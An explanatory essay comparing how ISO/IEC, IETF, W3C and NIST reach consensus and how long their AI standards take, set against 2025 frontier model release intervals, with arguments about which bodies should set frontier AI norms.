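# Can consensus-based technical standards keep pace with frontier AI releases?

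## How standards bodies reach agreement

A technical standard is a published document that sets out a common way to make, connect, manage or test something. Paper sizes, shipping containers and Wi-Fi depend on standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a rulebook, define a standard more narrowly, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that offers rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi note in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that some scholars also count rules from business consortia and open-source communities if those rules set the norm in practice. A specification that becomes the norm through adoption, without approval by a standards body, is called a de facto standard.

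Governments and companies now want standards for artificial intelligence too. The leading developers release new frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available) every few months, while a formal standard usually takes years. Much of that time goes into reaching agreement, so it helps to know what each body counts as agreement and who has to give it.

Hundreds of private organisations write information-technology standards, but relatively few of them work on AI, according to *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). ISO and IEC do most of their AI work in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the formats that web pages and browsers rely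 on. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write standards that can support EU law.

Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard unless something else requires it. A legislature can make a standard compulsory by citing it in law, or can let companies show compliance with a law by following the standard, as the EU intends for its AI Act. Public buyers can ask for a standard in procurement, and private buyers can write it into a contract. Market pressure is less formal, as when a large customer demands a certificate and its suppliers comply. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that market pressure will work as well for AI as it has elsewhere, because general-purpose models sell into every sector and no single buyer dominates. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who reported low adoption, with a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

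The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, although it allows broad exceptions. A document that qualifies as an international standard therefore has a standing with governments that a company's own policy lacks.

### Consensus and rough consensus

The directives that govern ISO and IEC technical work define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). Consensus also requires an effort to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not require unanimity. Opposition counts as sustained only if an important part of the interests concerned has stated it at minuted meetings and kept it up. The committee's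 leadership decides case by case which interests count as important. One expert who keeps objecting will therefore not normally prevent consensus, but a whole group of manufacturers might.

The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but it does not have to succeed, because the directives expressly deny objectors a veto and a party that loses can appeal. If the leadership doubts whether a revised draft has consensus, it may treat approval by two-thirds of the participating countries as enough to move on. The ISO/IEC rule therefore allows more discretion than the definition suggests, with the hard limits applying later, in the ballots.

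The IETF asks for rough consensus, and the fullest account of the idea is Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014). A working group's chair may declare rough consensus once the group has truly considered each objection and made an informed decision that it has been answered or is not serious enough to stop the work, even if the objector remains unsatisfied. The number of people on each side is not supposed to matter. Resnick rejects the thinking behind earlier IETF guidance, which referred to the group's "dominant view" and described 51% as too little and 99% as more than enough. A chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion and start a discussion. Resnick concedes that IETF practice had drifted towards voting, and his document offers advice without changing any rules.

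The two tests give different results in a case that Resnick invents. About six experts in a small working group design a protocol around a well-known algorithm. One of them prefers a more elegant algorithm that runs especially well on their own hardware. The others reply that the existing one is widely deployed, carries less risk and works acceptably even on that hardware. The objector then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to post messages of support. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Resnick argues that the chair may still declare rough consensus, because the group has answered the objection and the hundred messages add no new argument.

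Suppose the same objection comes up in an ISO/IEC committee, and the objectors include most makers of that hardware. They are an important part of the interests concerned, so if they keep up their opposition, the definition of consensus is not met, however good the answer they received. If the leadership goes ahead anyway, 20 participating countries might vote on the draft, with 14 voting yes and six, whose industries make the hardware, voting no with technical comments. The 70% yes vote clears the two-thirds threshold, but a draft also fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Here 30% are, so the draft fails whether or not anyone has answered the objection.

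A few objectors can also prevent rough consensus. In another of Resnick's examples, a hundred people support a protocol and a few point out that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the objection, there is no rough consensus, even if the person who raised it has since left. The leadership of an ISO/IEC committee could judge that a few experts were not an important part of the interests concerned, record their view and proceed. The IETF test is therefore slower than the ISO/IEC one when a lone engineer has a good argument, though it is quicker when a large bloc has run out of them.

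### From proposal to publication

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one for each country, such as the British Standards Institution. AI companies cannot join, but a national body can appoint their staff to a working group as experts, who act in a personal capacity. Staff can also take part through an outside organisation that has a formal liaison with the committee. Countries that commit to active work on a committee are its participating members and must vote on its drafts. Others may observe and comment.

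| ISO/IEC stage | Document | Who decides, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds must approve, and at least four or five must commit experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group, by consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for at least eight weeks, and the committee's chair judges whether there is consensus |
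| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies may vote, over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of participating members' votes must be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies may vote, over six weeks, with the same thresholds and no further technical changes |

Most of the bargaining happens at the committee stage. Committees must respond to every comment, and they circulate new drafts until the chair finds consensus or the members abandon the project. Even if every draft passes the first time, the default voting and comment periods in the table add up to 38 weeks, not including the time spent writing. A chair can shorten the process by skipping the committee draft if the experts already agree, and a draft that passes enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication. For a subject that is still developing, a committee can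 also publish a technical specification if two-thirds of its participating members vote for it.

The IETF has no members. Anyone may join a working group's mailing list, write a proposal and post it as an Internet-Draft under their own name. If a working group adopts the draft, the group takes control of the text. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2025) was an individual draft that rewrote the IETF's own procedures. A working group adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. By July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, the replacement had reached its eleventh numbered revision and was in working group last call, when a chair asks the group whether a draft is ready to leave it.

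After that, a draft goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), whose members are the area directors who oversee the working groups. The IESG asks the whole IETF for comments and then decides. Resnick's document went through these steps, although it came from outside any working group. In its *Last Call* (2013), the IESG invited final comments until early November 2013, and it announced its approval the following April in its *Document Action* (2014). In June 2014 the text appeared as a Request for Comments, or RFC, the series in which the IETF publishes its finished documents. Only some RFCs are standards. These start as Proposed Standards, and many never advance to Internet Standard. IETF's *Process Document Anachronisms* (2026), a draft on outdated rules, repeats an old saying that the internet runs on Proposed Standards and raises the possibility of merging the two levels.

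W3C falls between the other two. Its members are organisations, each with a seat on an Advisory Committee, but early ideas often develop in community groups, which anyone can join. Those groups' reports are not standards, and formal work needs a working group with an approved charter, staffed by members' representatives and invited experts. The group needs approval from W3C's staff to publish a first working draft, but can revise it on its own authority. When the group thinks the design is finished, it asks the staff to approve a candidate recommendation, then has to show that people can implement the specification and that the implementations work together. The last step, to recommendation, requires a group decision, staff approval and a review by the Advisory Committee. Until August 2025 that review was a separate stage. Daoust (2025), in *Process 2025*, explains that the committee now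 reviews the candidate recommendation directly, which removes a step.

W3C's definition of consensus looks the strictest of the three. W3C (2023), the previous edition of its process rules, requires a substantial number of people to support a decision and nobody to sustain an objection. But the same rules let a chair who believes the group has duly considered the dissenters' concerns record a decision over their dissent and move on. Anyone, including a dissenter or a non-member, can then file a Formal Objection. The staff have up to 90 days to broker an agreement before they start forming a Council from two elected and appointed advisory groups. The Council should convene within 45 days and must report a delay if it has not decided within another 45. One person's reasoned complaint can therefore take W3C six months to resolve, which may be why the 2025 rules added a stage for settling complaints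 about a new group's charter before members review it. W3C (2025) lists fewer avoidable Formal Objections as one of the aims.

### Where NIST fits

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government measurement agency within the Department of Commerce, though discussions of AI standards often treat it as a consensus-based standards body. It publishes voluntary guidance, the best known being its AI Risk Management Framework, and asks for public comments on drafts. But NIST decides the final text, and no committee of outside interests has to agree to it. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation from March 2026, distinguishes agency guidelines from standards in the ISO sense, which require consensus and a recognised body.

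US agencies are one set of stakeholders among many in standards bodies. NIST's staff bring research and draft text to SC 42, where they have worked on testing AI systems, including two parts on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). NIST also edits an SC 42 project on how to report AI incidents. The agency is trying out a process where it writes an advanced draft with public input and hands it to a standards body to finish. NIST can issue guidance faster than a committee can because it needs fewer people's consent, but for the same reason its guidance is not a voluntary consensus standard.

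### Tests of legitimacy

Two lists are the usual measure of whether a process deserves deference. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees the agreement on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for international standards:

- transparency
- openness
- impartiality and consensus
- effectiveness and relevance
- coherence, meaning that bodies should not duplicate or contradict one another's work
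- a development dimension, meaning that poorer countries should have a real chance to take part

ISO and IEC present their directives as a way to safeguard these principles.

The US list is in Circular A-119, an instruction from the Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies, last revised in 2016. It directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of rules written specially for government, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A body that makes such standards must provide openness, a balance of interests with no single one dominating, due process, an appeals procedure and consensus, which the circular defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. None of the five attributes concerns speed, and if anything they slow the work, since due process includes enough time to review drafts and prepare objections.

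Under the WTO's principle of effectiveness and relevance, a standard should respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific and technological developments. A standard for a kind of model that nobody uses any more would fail this test, however widely the standards body had consulted. ISO and IEC list timeliness as an aim of their procedures, and they tell committees to cancel or convert a project that will finish so late that the market adopts something else. By the WTO's own measure, then, something like speed is part of what makes a standard legitimate. The principles do conflict, though, because transparency requires adequate time for comment, and the WTO gives no rule for how much relevance a body may give up for another round of comments.

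### Four kinds of standard

A data format would probably be finished before a rule about fairness, even if both went through the same committee and ballots. AI standards can usefully be divided into those for interoperability, management processes, tests and behaviour.

Interoperability standards let products from different makers work together. Companies mostly want them, because a shared format opens markets. Engineers can settle many disputes by testing two implementations together. Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for these standards in advanced AI, where models from different companies seldom need to work together. AI agents, which call on other software and sometimes on each other, may be changing that. NIST works on protocols for agents and notes that some come from outside formal standards bodies.

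Management standards describe what an organisation does. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its risks, document its data and communicate with customers, and an independent auditor can check that it does so. The text names no particular model, so it does not go out of date with each new release, which is an advantage when releases come every few months. For the same reason, a certificate provides little information about how any given model will act.

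Testing standards specify how to measure properties such as a model's error rate or its resistance to attack, and they depend on measurement science that is often unfinished. NIST considers testing methods and metrics urgent and ready for standardisation, but it thinks the datasets used in testing need more scientific work first. Laboratories may also have to run a method on the same systems and compare results before a committee can trust it. ISO and IEC don't count these trials towards a project's official development time, which protects the project from cancellation but doesn't make the standard available sooner.

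Behaviour standards would state what a model should or should not do, such as when it should refuse a request or what counts as treating two job applicants fairly. In their study of fairness in language models, Roberts and Ziosi note that discrimination law differs from country to country, no formula for fairness fits every context, and a gain in fairness can reduce accuracy. Engineers can test whether a model meets a given definition of fairness, but the results don't determine which definition a committee should choose, so delegates may reject a draft over disagreements that further experiments would not resolve.

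## Standards timelines and model release intervals compared

ISO and IEC took at least 34 months to develop each of six recent AI standards, from the formal start of the project to publication, and the slowest took more than four years. In 2025, a leading AI company typically released a major new model about every two months. Both figures depend on what one counts, and that choice can make the gap several times larger or smaller.

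### Development times

ISO measures a standard's development time from the date a committee's members approve the new project. That date is hard to find for ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which defines the terms that other AI standards use. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021) records that SC 42 took on the project, already approved, at its first meeting in April 2018. The standard came out on 19 July 2022, so development took at least 51 months.

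ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), the guidance on risk management, took 44 to 52 months to develop, depending on the starting date used. SC 42 lists the project's approval as 13 February 2019, which gives 48 months. A copy of ISO's own web page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, lists it as 6 June 2019, which gives 44. Counting from October 2018, when SC 42 authorised the ballot on the proposal, gives 52. Chris Meserole may have counted from that ballot when he said the ISO/IEC standard on AI risk took four to five years. Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI developers set up, called that far too long, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

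The members of SC 42 approved work on the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on 26 August 2020, a week after they approved work on 5338, which covers the processes in an AI system's life cycle. The two standards came out two days apart in December 2023, after 40 months each. SC 42's guidance on assessing an AI system's impact, ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), took 34 months. A different subcommittee, SC 27, wrote ISO/IEC 27090, which is about attacks on AI systems. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page from a website for security practitioners, dates the start of that work to 2022 without giving a month. ISO and IEC published the standard in October 2026, so it took between 45 and 57 months.

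| Document | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, vocabulary | April 2018 or earlier | 19 July 2022 | 51 or more |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | 13 February 2019 | 6 February 2023 | 48 |
| ISO/IEC 5338, life cycle processes | 19 August 2020 | 20 December 2023 | 40 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management system | 26 August 2020 | 18 December 2023 | 40 |
| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | 9 August 2022 | 28 May 2025 | 34 |
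| ISO/IEC 27090, security threats | 2022 | 14 October 2026 | 45 to 57 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 29 July 2021, request for information | 26 January 2023 | 18 |
| NIST generative AI profile | 30 October 2023, executive order | 26 July 2024 | 9 |
| W3C Web Neural Network API | 23 September 2021, first working draft | 30 March 2023, candidate recommendation only | 18 |
| IETF, median document published in 2020 | First draft | RFC | Over 36 |

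The median for the six ISO/IEC standards is about three and a half years. NIST's documents took much less time, as one would expect of an agency that decides its own text. President Biden's executive order also set a 270-day deadline for the generative AI profile, a companion to the Risk Management Framework that covers systems producing text, images and other content. NIST published it on the last day. No outside authority sets such deadlines for ISO/IEC committees, although a project that misses its limit dates risks cancellation.

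The W3C example, a specification that lets web pages run machine-learning models on the user's own hardware, took 18 months to go from first working draft to candidate recommendation, a stage before full recommendation. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin et al., 2021) measured the time from first draft to publication across the IETF's whole RFC series. The median rose from about 15 months in 2001 to over three years in 2020. Very few of those documents concern AI, so the figure describes the IETF's general pace.

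Ranking the bodies on these numbers requires care because their timelines start at different points. The IETF's starts when anyone posts a first draft, often before a working group has adopted it, while ISO's starts only after a proposal has passed a ballot. An ISO project timed from its first draft would look slower than it does in the table.

### Planned and actual times

An ISO planning chart lists three tracks for committees, of 18, 24 and 36 months. An older ISO planner had tracks of 24, 36 and 48 months, with 36 as the default. Of the six AI standards, only 42005 finished within 36 months, and none came close to 24. The vocabulary standard took longer than 48 months, and the risk guidance finished one week short of 48.

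The catalogue records for two of the standards give both planned and actual publication dates. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023) was due on 19 August 2023, 36 months after approval, and came out four months late. The impact assessment guidance (ISO/IEC, 2025) was due on 9 August 2025, also 36 months after its start, and came out ten weeks early. Overruns against the 36-month plan are therefore fairly modest for most of these documents, but a committee that kept to its schedule would still take three years.

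The chart also shows that a committee can shorten the time it spends writing a draft, but the standard procedure after that takes about a year, however quickly the experts agree. Members have about 23 months to write the draft that goes to enquiry on the 36-month track, and about 11 on the 24-month track. On both tracks, the remaining 13 months are for preparing and translating the draft, holding the enquiry ballot, dealing with comments and processing the text for publication. The same 13 months on the 18-month track would leave about five for writing.

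ISO tells committees to allow 20 weeks after enquiry voting if the draft also needs a final ballot, and 16 if it can go straight to publication. The standard on security threats took longer. Voting on its enquiry draft had closed by 10 July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), but it didn't reach the final-draft stage until eight months later, on 12 March 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Publication followed on 14 October, another 31 weeks later, although the rules allow no technical changes to a final draft. The IETF isn't obviously faster at this last step. Resnick's paper on humming, which required no vote, took about seven months to go from the end of its last call to publication.

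Most of the time spent on the risk guidance came after the committee draft. ISO registered that draft on 1 June 2020, a year after its own start date for the project, and publication took another 32 months. SC 42 was still expecting to move the text to enquiry in September 2021, so the committee stage lasted at least 15 months. The dates don't show how many months went to real disagreement and how many to waiting for a meeting.

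There was certainly some waiting, because ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 holds two plenary meetings a year and schedules all its subgroups' in-person meetings for the same weeks, with calls in between. The committee was also short of experienced people. The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* reports seven documents published since the previous plan and 11 new projects, for a total of 29 under way. One expert, Peter Deussen, was editing both the risk guidance and the impact assessment guidance, and several other editors also had more than one project. The committee considered its resources sufficient but listed the training of new editors as a challenge.

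The pandemic is another possible explanation. SC 42 met only online from its fifth plenary to its ninth, and it complained of call fatigue. The quickest of the six standards started in August 2022, as the committee was returning to in-person meetings. But work on 27090 began in the same year and took at least 11 months longer, so the pandemic can't be the full explanation.

Technical reports, which give information but set no requirements, can be quicker to produce than standards. SC 42 took 19 months to produce its technical report giving an overview of trustworthiness in AI. Its technical report on ethical and societal concerns took 40 months, as long as the management standard, even though the committee expressly avoided recommending any particular set of values. A change of editor in 2020 may explain part of that time. These are only two documents, but they suggest that a lower approval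 threshold does not guarantee speed when the subject is contentious.

### Release intervals

There is no agreed definition of a significant model release, so the table counts each new numbered version of a developer's leading general-purpose model and dates it from the day customers could first use it, even as a preview. It leaves out smaller and cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, specialised coding models, and updates that kept the same version number. It also leaves out GPT-4.1, which OpenAI offered to software developers two days before o3. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, a borderline case, because Anthropic presented it as its best model for coding, although the company sold a larger model at the time.

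| Developer | Significant releases in 2025 | Release intervals in days | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 48, 113, 97, 29 | 72.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude 4 (22 May), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 87, 75, 55, 56 | 65.5 |
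| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) | 48, 238 | 143 |

The median of all ten intervals is 65.5 days. Google's figure is based on only two intervals and means little by itself. The counts stop at the end of 2025, so they can't show whether the pace changed in 2026.

A committee that writes standards for the whole market has to account for all three companies, which together made 13 significant releases in the 309 days from 5 February to 11 December, or about one every 26 days.

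If only new whole-numbered generations count as releases, the interval is much longer, at about a year. In 2025, OpenAI started one with GPT-5, Anthropic with Claude 4 and Google with Gemini 3. But version numbers are a marketing decision, and a company can greatly change what a model does without moving to the next whole number.

### Illustration: releases during drafting

Dividing development time by release interval gives the number of releases that pass while a committee is at work:

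releases during drafting = development time ÷ release interval

The management standard took 1,209 days. At an interval of 65.5 days, one developer would make about 18 significant releases in that time. The same calculation gives about 16 releases for the impact assessment guidance, 22 for the risk guidance (counting from the committee's start date), eight for NIST's Risk Management Framework, and four for NIST's generative AI profile.

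These figures are illustrative, because the calculation applies 2025's pace of releases to all of the standards, most of which ISO and IEC had published before then. At the same pace, a committee that met ISO's 18-month track would see about eight releases from each developer, fewer than half as many as during the development of the management standard. Even if the experts wrote the draft in a day, the 13 months that follow drafting would be long enough for six releases from each developer. Under current procedures, no ISO/IEC standard could keep up with individual models.

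Under the stricter definition, the same development times are much less alarming. Development of the management standard spans about three generations, and development of a standard on the 18-month track spans one or two.

### Illustration: useful life left at publication

The number of releases matters less if the content survives them. Let H be how long the content stays valid, counted from the start of drafting, and L the development time. The share of the standard's useful life that remains on the day of publication is then:

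(H − L) / H

If the result is zero or below, the standard is already obsolete when it is published. The next table shows the result for three development times from the cases above: nine months for NIST's generative AI profile, 18 months for its Risk Management Framework or ISO's fastest track, and 40 months for the management standard. The values of H are assumptions.

| Content stays valid for | L = 9 months | L = 18 months | L = 40 months |
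|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25% | Obsolete | Obsolete |
| 24 months | 63% | 25% | Obsolete |
| 48 months | 81% | 63% | 17% |
| 120 months | 93% | 85% | 67% |

The formula can also be written as 1 − L/H, so the share depends only on the ratio of development time to the life of the content. Halving the development time has the same effect as doubling the life of the content. A standards body can therefore raise the share by working faster or by choosing content that lasts longer, and the second may well be easier for a committee with a 13-month tail. The management standard, which names no particular model, is an example of longer-lasting content.

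Nobody has measured H directly for these documents, but the vocabulary standard gives a rough lower bound. A first amendment has reached committee draft, according to ISO/IEC (2022), and ISO/IEC (2025) registered a second on 26 October 2025. An amendment adds to or changes parts of a standard and leaves the rest in force. Most of the vocabulary was therefore still in use 90 months after April 2018, and with L at 51 months at least 43% of its useful life remained at publication. This is the slowest SC 42 project in the comparison, and it hardly looks obsolete. (If members approved the project well before April 2018, both times get longer and the share falls a little.)

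The management standard's record is more mixed. According to a proposal for a new standard on the Bureau of Indian Standards website, 42001 has controls for risks in the design and operation of AI systems but none for the risks of generative AI. 42001 had reached the committee draft stage by September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and was published 13 months after that release. A proposal has to show a gap to justify new work, so its description of the existing standard isn't neutral. Still, the procedures in 42001 could remain usable while the list of risks that an organisation runs through them is out of date. H would then differ between parts of the standard, and a single value for the whole would hide this.

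### Where the comparison misleads

The formula assumes that the committee fixes the content on the first day, but committees revise their drafts for years and can add new material until the final-draft stage. The text of 27090 covers prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the material that a model reads, along with older problems such as poisoned training data. Its technical content was final by March 2026, seven months before publication. At 2025's pace, each developer makes about three releases in that time. If the content stays valid for 24 months after it became final, 71% of that period remained at publication. Counted from the start of the project, the same 24 months would have ended long before publication.

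A standard's scope is harder to revise than its text. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post from mid-2026, objects that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks and gives too little weight to design flaws, bugs, insiders and harm to people outside the organisation that owns the system. It also notes that the standard leaves out criminals who use AI systems against others, a risk that became much more visible when public chatbots spread in 2023. The long development time does not fully explain these omissions, because the post concedes that some of the risks were predictable in 2022 and says it is unclear why the scope was so narrow. A committee that had finished in 18 months with the same scope would have left out the same risks.

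Formal start dates leave out earlier work, and the amount left out varies between standards bodies. Developers had discussed the W3C specification in a community group since 2018, three years before its first working draft. In January 2021, Congress told NIST to write a risk framework, about seven months before the agency asked the public for ideas. NIST's trial of giving standards bodies an advanced draft could shorten the formal development time without shortening the work by as much, because some of the writing would happen before the formal start date.

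Publication dates, by contrast, can overstate the wait, because people can use a draft. According to *Information technology*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, a draft of the impact assessment guidance was on sale in February 2024, 15 months before the final version. A company that bought it could have started writing assessments 18 months after the project began, but it risked the text changing, and no auditor or regulator had to accept the result. A company that wanted advice therefore waited about half as long as the table suggests, while a public buyer that needed a finished standard to cite in a contract had to wait the full 34 months.

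A new release also doesn't necessarily change what a standard should require. The impact assessment guidance explains when an organisation should assess a system and what it should write down. A company that switched from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 29 days later, might have had to repeat an assessment, but the instructions would have stayed the same. A test with a fixed set of questions is more likely to need revision, because a new model may answer all of them correctly, and the test could then no longer distinguish good models from better ones. New kinds of product, such as public chatbots, arrive less often than new models and at irregular intervals, so the average release interval is a poor guide to when the next new kind will arrive.

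## The view that formal bodies should not set norms for frontier models

Standards bodies could respond to these timelines by leaving the fastest-changing norms to other organisations. Roberts and Ziosi make the fullest case for this. They want ISO and similar bodies to work on "trailing-edge" problems, which the field already understands well, and newer, more agile organisations to handle "leading-edge" ones, such as how to test the latest models.

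The argument has four parts. Knowledge about frontier models is new, and a few companies hold most of it. Taking part in a formal committee takes more time and money than many useful contributors have. Some disputes are about values, which technical committees are poorly placed to settle. And a standard that arrives late can tie companies to an outdated practice.

Much of the evidence comes from Roberts and Ziosi's interviews with 50 experts, whom they chose to cover as many positions as possible, including people who write standards in formal bodies, people in rival organisations such as business consortia, and people in government and industry who use standards. The interviewees credited the formal bodies with a strong reputation, robust procedures, broad international representation and a record of influential standards. They also named four weaknesses: low adoption, unequal participation,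 difficulty with value-laden subjects, and slow responses to fast and complex technical change.

These are perceptions, and nobody has measured the outcomes. No public dataset records who adopts which standard, so readers can't check the reports of low adoption. The interviews concentrated on fairness in language models, a case that Roberts and Ziosi say isn't meant to represent all of AI. An ISO research grant supported the study, which makes its advice that ISO do less at the frontier a little more persuasive.

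### Knowledge held inside companies

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a response to NIST's plan for a testing standard, explains why frontier models are hard for a committee to write standards for. It contrasts them with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, which has a narrow range of inputs and outputs and well-understood risks, so it is fairly easy to say what a tester should check. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might be able to do, and some abilities in biology or hacking could lead to irreversible harm.

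Developers have responded with safety frameworks, documents that state which dangerous capabilities a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards, mainly ISO 31000, which covers risk of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies that standard to AI. It finds gaps in both the frameworks and the standards.

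| Part of the process | Often missing from company frameworks | Rare or absent in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A commitment of enough resources, and a check that the framework itself works | Reporting of serious incidents, and testing by outsiders |
| Thresholds | Reasons for the level chosen, and a link to severity and likelihood | Guidance for models with no single intended use |
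| Finding risks | A definition of risk, and a way to look beyond a preset list | Techniques that someone has tried on new frontier risks |
| Analysis | An account of how test results translate into real-world risk | Early signs that trigger a deeper evaluation |
| Reducing risk | A plan for putting safeguards in place | Safeguards specific to frontier models, such as staged release |

The gaps in the standards are what one would expect if developers hold the useful knowledge, but the gaps in company frameworks are serious too. Aviation allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, while the company frameworks mostly describe a disaster to be avoided without setting a limit on its probability. It is also unclear whether a company's tiers for biological weapons and automated AI research represent the same level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may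 deal with some of this internally, in which case outsiders can't check it.

If a few companies hold the knowledge, that is a poor reason to let them write the norms alone. It calls for more outside scrutiny of what they do with it. Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice* reports a related point that Udbhav Tiwari, a vice president at the messaging service Signal, made at a conference in July 2025. He said that people often understand AI risks poorly because the risks occur in closed or proprietary settings, and that model documentation had become less detailed over the past several years.

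Some of the expertise is now outside the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models for three years. James Gealy, who co-wrote the comparison, works for SaferAI, a French non-profit, and edits an ISO/IEC draft on benchmarking and red-teaming language models, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*.

### The cost of taking part

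One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in standards work. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on it, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but interviewees said that richer countries send far larger delegations and that members from poorer ones often abstain. A company with offices in several countries can also place experts on several national committees, and so influence more than one vote.

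Attempts to widen participation have slowed the work. Many participants couldn't attend consistently, and new arrivals reopened questions that the group had nearly settled.

Formal committees are clearly less open in practice than their rules suggest, but the alternatives aren't necessarily more open. A charity that can spare five hours a week for SC 42 would have no seat on the board of a consortium run by AI developers. Roberts and Ziosi suggest small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, along with better training. These would make participation easier while keeping the work in the formal bodies.

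Interviewees in 2025 gave a different reason why several leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards work. They said these companies had no tradition of taking part and little incentive to learn how.

That has changed quickly. In Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), the transcript of a panel in February, OpenAI's standards lead said that the company had just obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that her company had not invested heavily in standards before but now treated them as an utmost priority, because regulations already refer to standards that don't exist yet. Legal pressure seems to have led these companies to engage with formal standards after invitations from the formal bodies had failed to.

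### Disputes about values

The four-fifths rule, an American test for fairness in hiring, shows why a committee might struggle to set norms. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate is a possible sign of discrimination. Suppose a model picks 50% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants. The ratio is 84%, so the model passes. One interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK under its equality law.

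SC 42's technical report on bias treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. Some interviewees thought this sort of restraint was right, because a standards body can give more general technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position. Others doubted that anyone could set an international standard for fairness, because it depends so much on context.

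The objection that setting norms is not a technical choice is probably the most convincing part of the case where fairness is concerned, but the choice is no more technical when a consortium or a company makes it. Setting a threshold for catastrophic risk also involves a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, even though nearly everyone agrees that an AI-assisted epidemic would be terrible. Companies now make that judgement and seldom explain it. A legislature has a better claim to make it, and a standards body could then write the methods for checking compliance.

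### Fixing a practice too early or too late

Once a law, contract or certificate refers to a standard, companies have a reason to keep following it even after better methods appear. A committee can cause this problem by writing a standard before the science is ready or finishing it after the technology has changed.

Roberts and Ziosi find signs of the second in existing work on bias, much of which assumes a system that sorts people or things into categories. If a model shortlists job applicants, a tester can compare the rates at which it picks different groups. A chatbot produces text, so there is often no single rate to compare, and it may treat people unfairly through stereotypes as well as decisions. A developer could follow the older method carefully and learn little about its chatbot. Interviewees also worried that a model may change so soon after certification that the certificate loses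 its value. They thought certifying the organisation instead might work better.

Ziosi and colleagues have the same concern about general risk standards, which committees designed before general-purpose AI and update too rarely to keep up with frontier AI. ISO reviews its standards every five years. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that a committee can start a revision at any time. However, the new text still has to go through the committee.

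The harm from outdated standards is still mostly a prediction. Roberts and Ziosi give no example of a frontier developer that kept a bad practice because an ISO standard required it. They also find low adoption, which makes such cases less likely because a standard can't hold back companies that don't follow it. The risk will grow as laws come to rely on standards, and it is greater for standards that set a fixed test than for those that describe a general procedure.

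### What Meserole and the Frontier Model Forum want

At a UN-organised summit in July 2025, Chris Meserole complained that four to five years was far too long for the ISO/IEC risk standard. In the same session, reported in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), he explained the urgency by saying that some frontier risks could appear very quickly and at extreme scale, with the harm becoming visible only when it is too late to act. He argued that developers therefore need to identify these risks in advance, and that existing risk methods don't always let them do so.

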